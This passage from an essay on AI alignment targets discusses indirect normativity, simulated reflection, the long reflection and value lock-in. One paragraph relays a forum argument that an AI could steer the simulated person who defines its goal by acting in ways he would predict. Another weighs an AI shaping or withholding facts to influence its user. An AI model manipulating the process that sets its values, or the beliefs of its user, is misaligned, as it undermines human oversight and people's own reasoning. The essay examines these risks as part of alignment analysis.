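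### A protected place to think

We could try to control the conditions in which people form their wishes, instead of restricting the wishes themselves. Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) gives a precise version of this idea. Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's term for describing a process that would find the right goal, instead of stating the goal. According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, Christiano proposes that the designers write a mathematical model of one human brain and specify an environment in which it would spend centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's goal would be whatever the modeled brain decides at the end.

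Nobody has to run the simulation to define the goal. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the goal to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but extremely hard to calculate. The AI would pursue its best estimate of the simulation's result.

A propagandist can't reach a person who exists only as part of a definition, and Dr. Evil gains nothing by copying himself. But the person also can't befriend an outsider, as Huckleberry Finn befriended Jim, unless the designers include an outsider in the person's environment. Yudkowsky's objection to judging people by what they would decide in a padded cell also applies here.

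Relying on one person also makes mistakes more harmful. Suppose he has the same one-in-a-thousand chance each year of arriving at the loyalty creed, and would never give it up. After 500 years, there is a 39% chance that he holds the creed and that it shapes the AI's whole goal. In a population of billions with the same odds, 39% would hold it, and the others could outvote them.

The designers could run many copies of the person in separate environments and require three-quarters of them to agree. An idea that spreads only through contact would then stay with the copy that invented it. But if every copy might invent the creed independently, three-quarters of them would hold it after about 1,400 years. Isolation doesn't protect people from ideas they are likely to think of by themselves, so the designers would also have to limit how long the copies run.

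A LessWrong commenter argued that an AI whose goal is whatever the simulated person decides would benefit if he decided on something easy, and might be able to influence him. It can't send him a message, but he might try to predict what it will do and take this into account. The AI could then influence his decision by acting in a way that he would predict. Another participant replied that this can't happen if the person pays no attention to the AI. That seems right, but he would have to avoid thinking carefully about the AI while spending centuries choosing its goal.

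Christiano said the proposal was the first precisely specified goal he knew of that wouldn't "obviously lead to terrible consequences" if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution. Wei Dai liked it partly because it doesn't assume a particular theory of what morality is.

Dai is also interested in AI that would protect living people's thinking. He asked Christiano whether an AI could accept correction from an idealised version of its user instead of the actual one, and Christiano thought it could. For example, if Fred came home furious after a political rally and told his AI to block every opposing view, the AI could consider what Fred would say if he were rested and among friends. Fred would still live with other people, but a bad evening couldn't permanently change what his AI let him hear.

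This works only if the AI can decide which influences to protect Fred from. A commenter on *The case for more alignment target analysis (ATA)* asked how an AI should distinguish explaining something from trying to change a person's mind. Suppose Bob asks a factual question, and the AI can predict that the plain answer will overturn his entire morality. A slightly vaguer answer would change him much less, but in a completely different direction. The AI can't avoid influencing Bob, because even refusing to answer would affect his beliefs.

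A plain answer seems best when Bob has asked for one, since an AI that softens facts to preserve people's morals would have shielded many slaveholders from facts that might have changed their minds. But that policy won't help when Bob doesn't know what to ask, or when the AI has time to tell him only ten of a thousand true facts. Dai recognised a similar difficulty. An AI that is very cautious about corrupting its user may be unable to ask him anything and so make poor but safe choices, while a less cautious one may corrupt him despite trying hard not to. Dai also worries that many people already gain status in their groups by refusing to reconsider their views, and so might ask their AIs to keep those views from changing.

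### The long reflection

Living people could also do the reflecting themselves, without handing their decision to an AI. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, recommends this in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and similar disasters, then spend as long as it needed considering what kind of future would be best, and only afterwards do anything irreversible on a large scale. He and Will MacAskill call the second stage the long reflection.

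We would lose little by waiting. Ord estimates that the part of the universe we could ever affect shrinks by about one part in five billion each year. If so, 10,000 years of reflection would put about two millionths of it out of reach, and even a slightly better choice would outweigh that loss.

The long reflection has no protection against real persuasion. People would argue, advertise and start religions, and AI systems might help them do it. If the loyalty creed spread as it does in the simple model, it would reach 63% of living people after 1,000 years, the same share as in the simulation. But people outside the creed could watch it spread, interview former followers, and see how current followers treated outsiders. Children would also grow up and judge their parents' ideas afresh, which needn't happen in an extrapolation of the people alive today.

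Most importantly, people could change their minds. Even a small chance of correcting a mistake adds up over centuries if nobody can make the mistake permanent. But under CEV, people might not learn that the creed had won until the AI began to act on it.

The economist Robin Hanson objects that holding everyone back from irreversible steps for so long would require something like a world government with the power to forbid change. Such a government might prevent the disagreements that the reflection needs, or refuse to step down when it was over. MacAskill discusses a similar tension, which he calls the lock-in paradox, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). We may have to lock in some institutions and ideas, such as free speech, to stop people from locking in all their other values.

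MacAskill doubts that a full long reflection will happen, and treats it as an ideal to approach. He would preserve many different societies, protect free debate, and let people move between countries, so that better ideas have a chance to win. This would help when people can see which societies are good to live in, but it would help less with beings who can't move or speak for themselves. For example, people might move to a rich and friendly country whose wealth depended on mistreating animals or artificial minds.

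### Growing within human traditions

People who reflected for centuries would probably use AI throughout, and those systems would need values before the reflection was finished. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, describing the character and behaviour it wants them to have. The company wants Claude's ethics to stay grounded in values and kinds of growth that people from deep strands of the human ethical tradition would recognise and endorse. It adds that these traditions are still growing, and that people within them are still finding ways to do better by their own standards.

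This resembles CEV in that people's own standards decide which changes count as improvements. But Anthropic is describing how an AI should behave, and doesn't ask Claude to calculate humanity's volition and carry it out. Claude may reach new moral conclusions, but Anthropic wants it to keep a very strong preference for conventional behaviour. If its reasoning seriously conflicts with basic values that most people share, Claude should suspect that the reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing each step seems.

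An AI that followed this advice would stop well before Armstrong 7 and refuse to destroy all life. It should also be harder to corrupt with a clever argument, because it wouldn't have to find the flaw before declining to act. But the protection is only as good as the values most people share. If a harmful creed had already become conventional, the AI might see what was wrong with it and still do little to oppose it.
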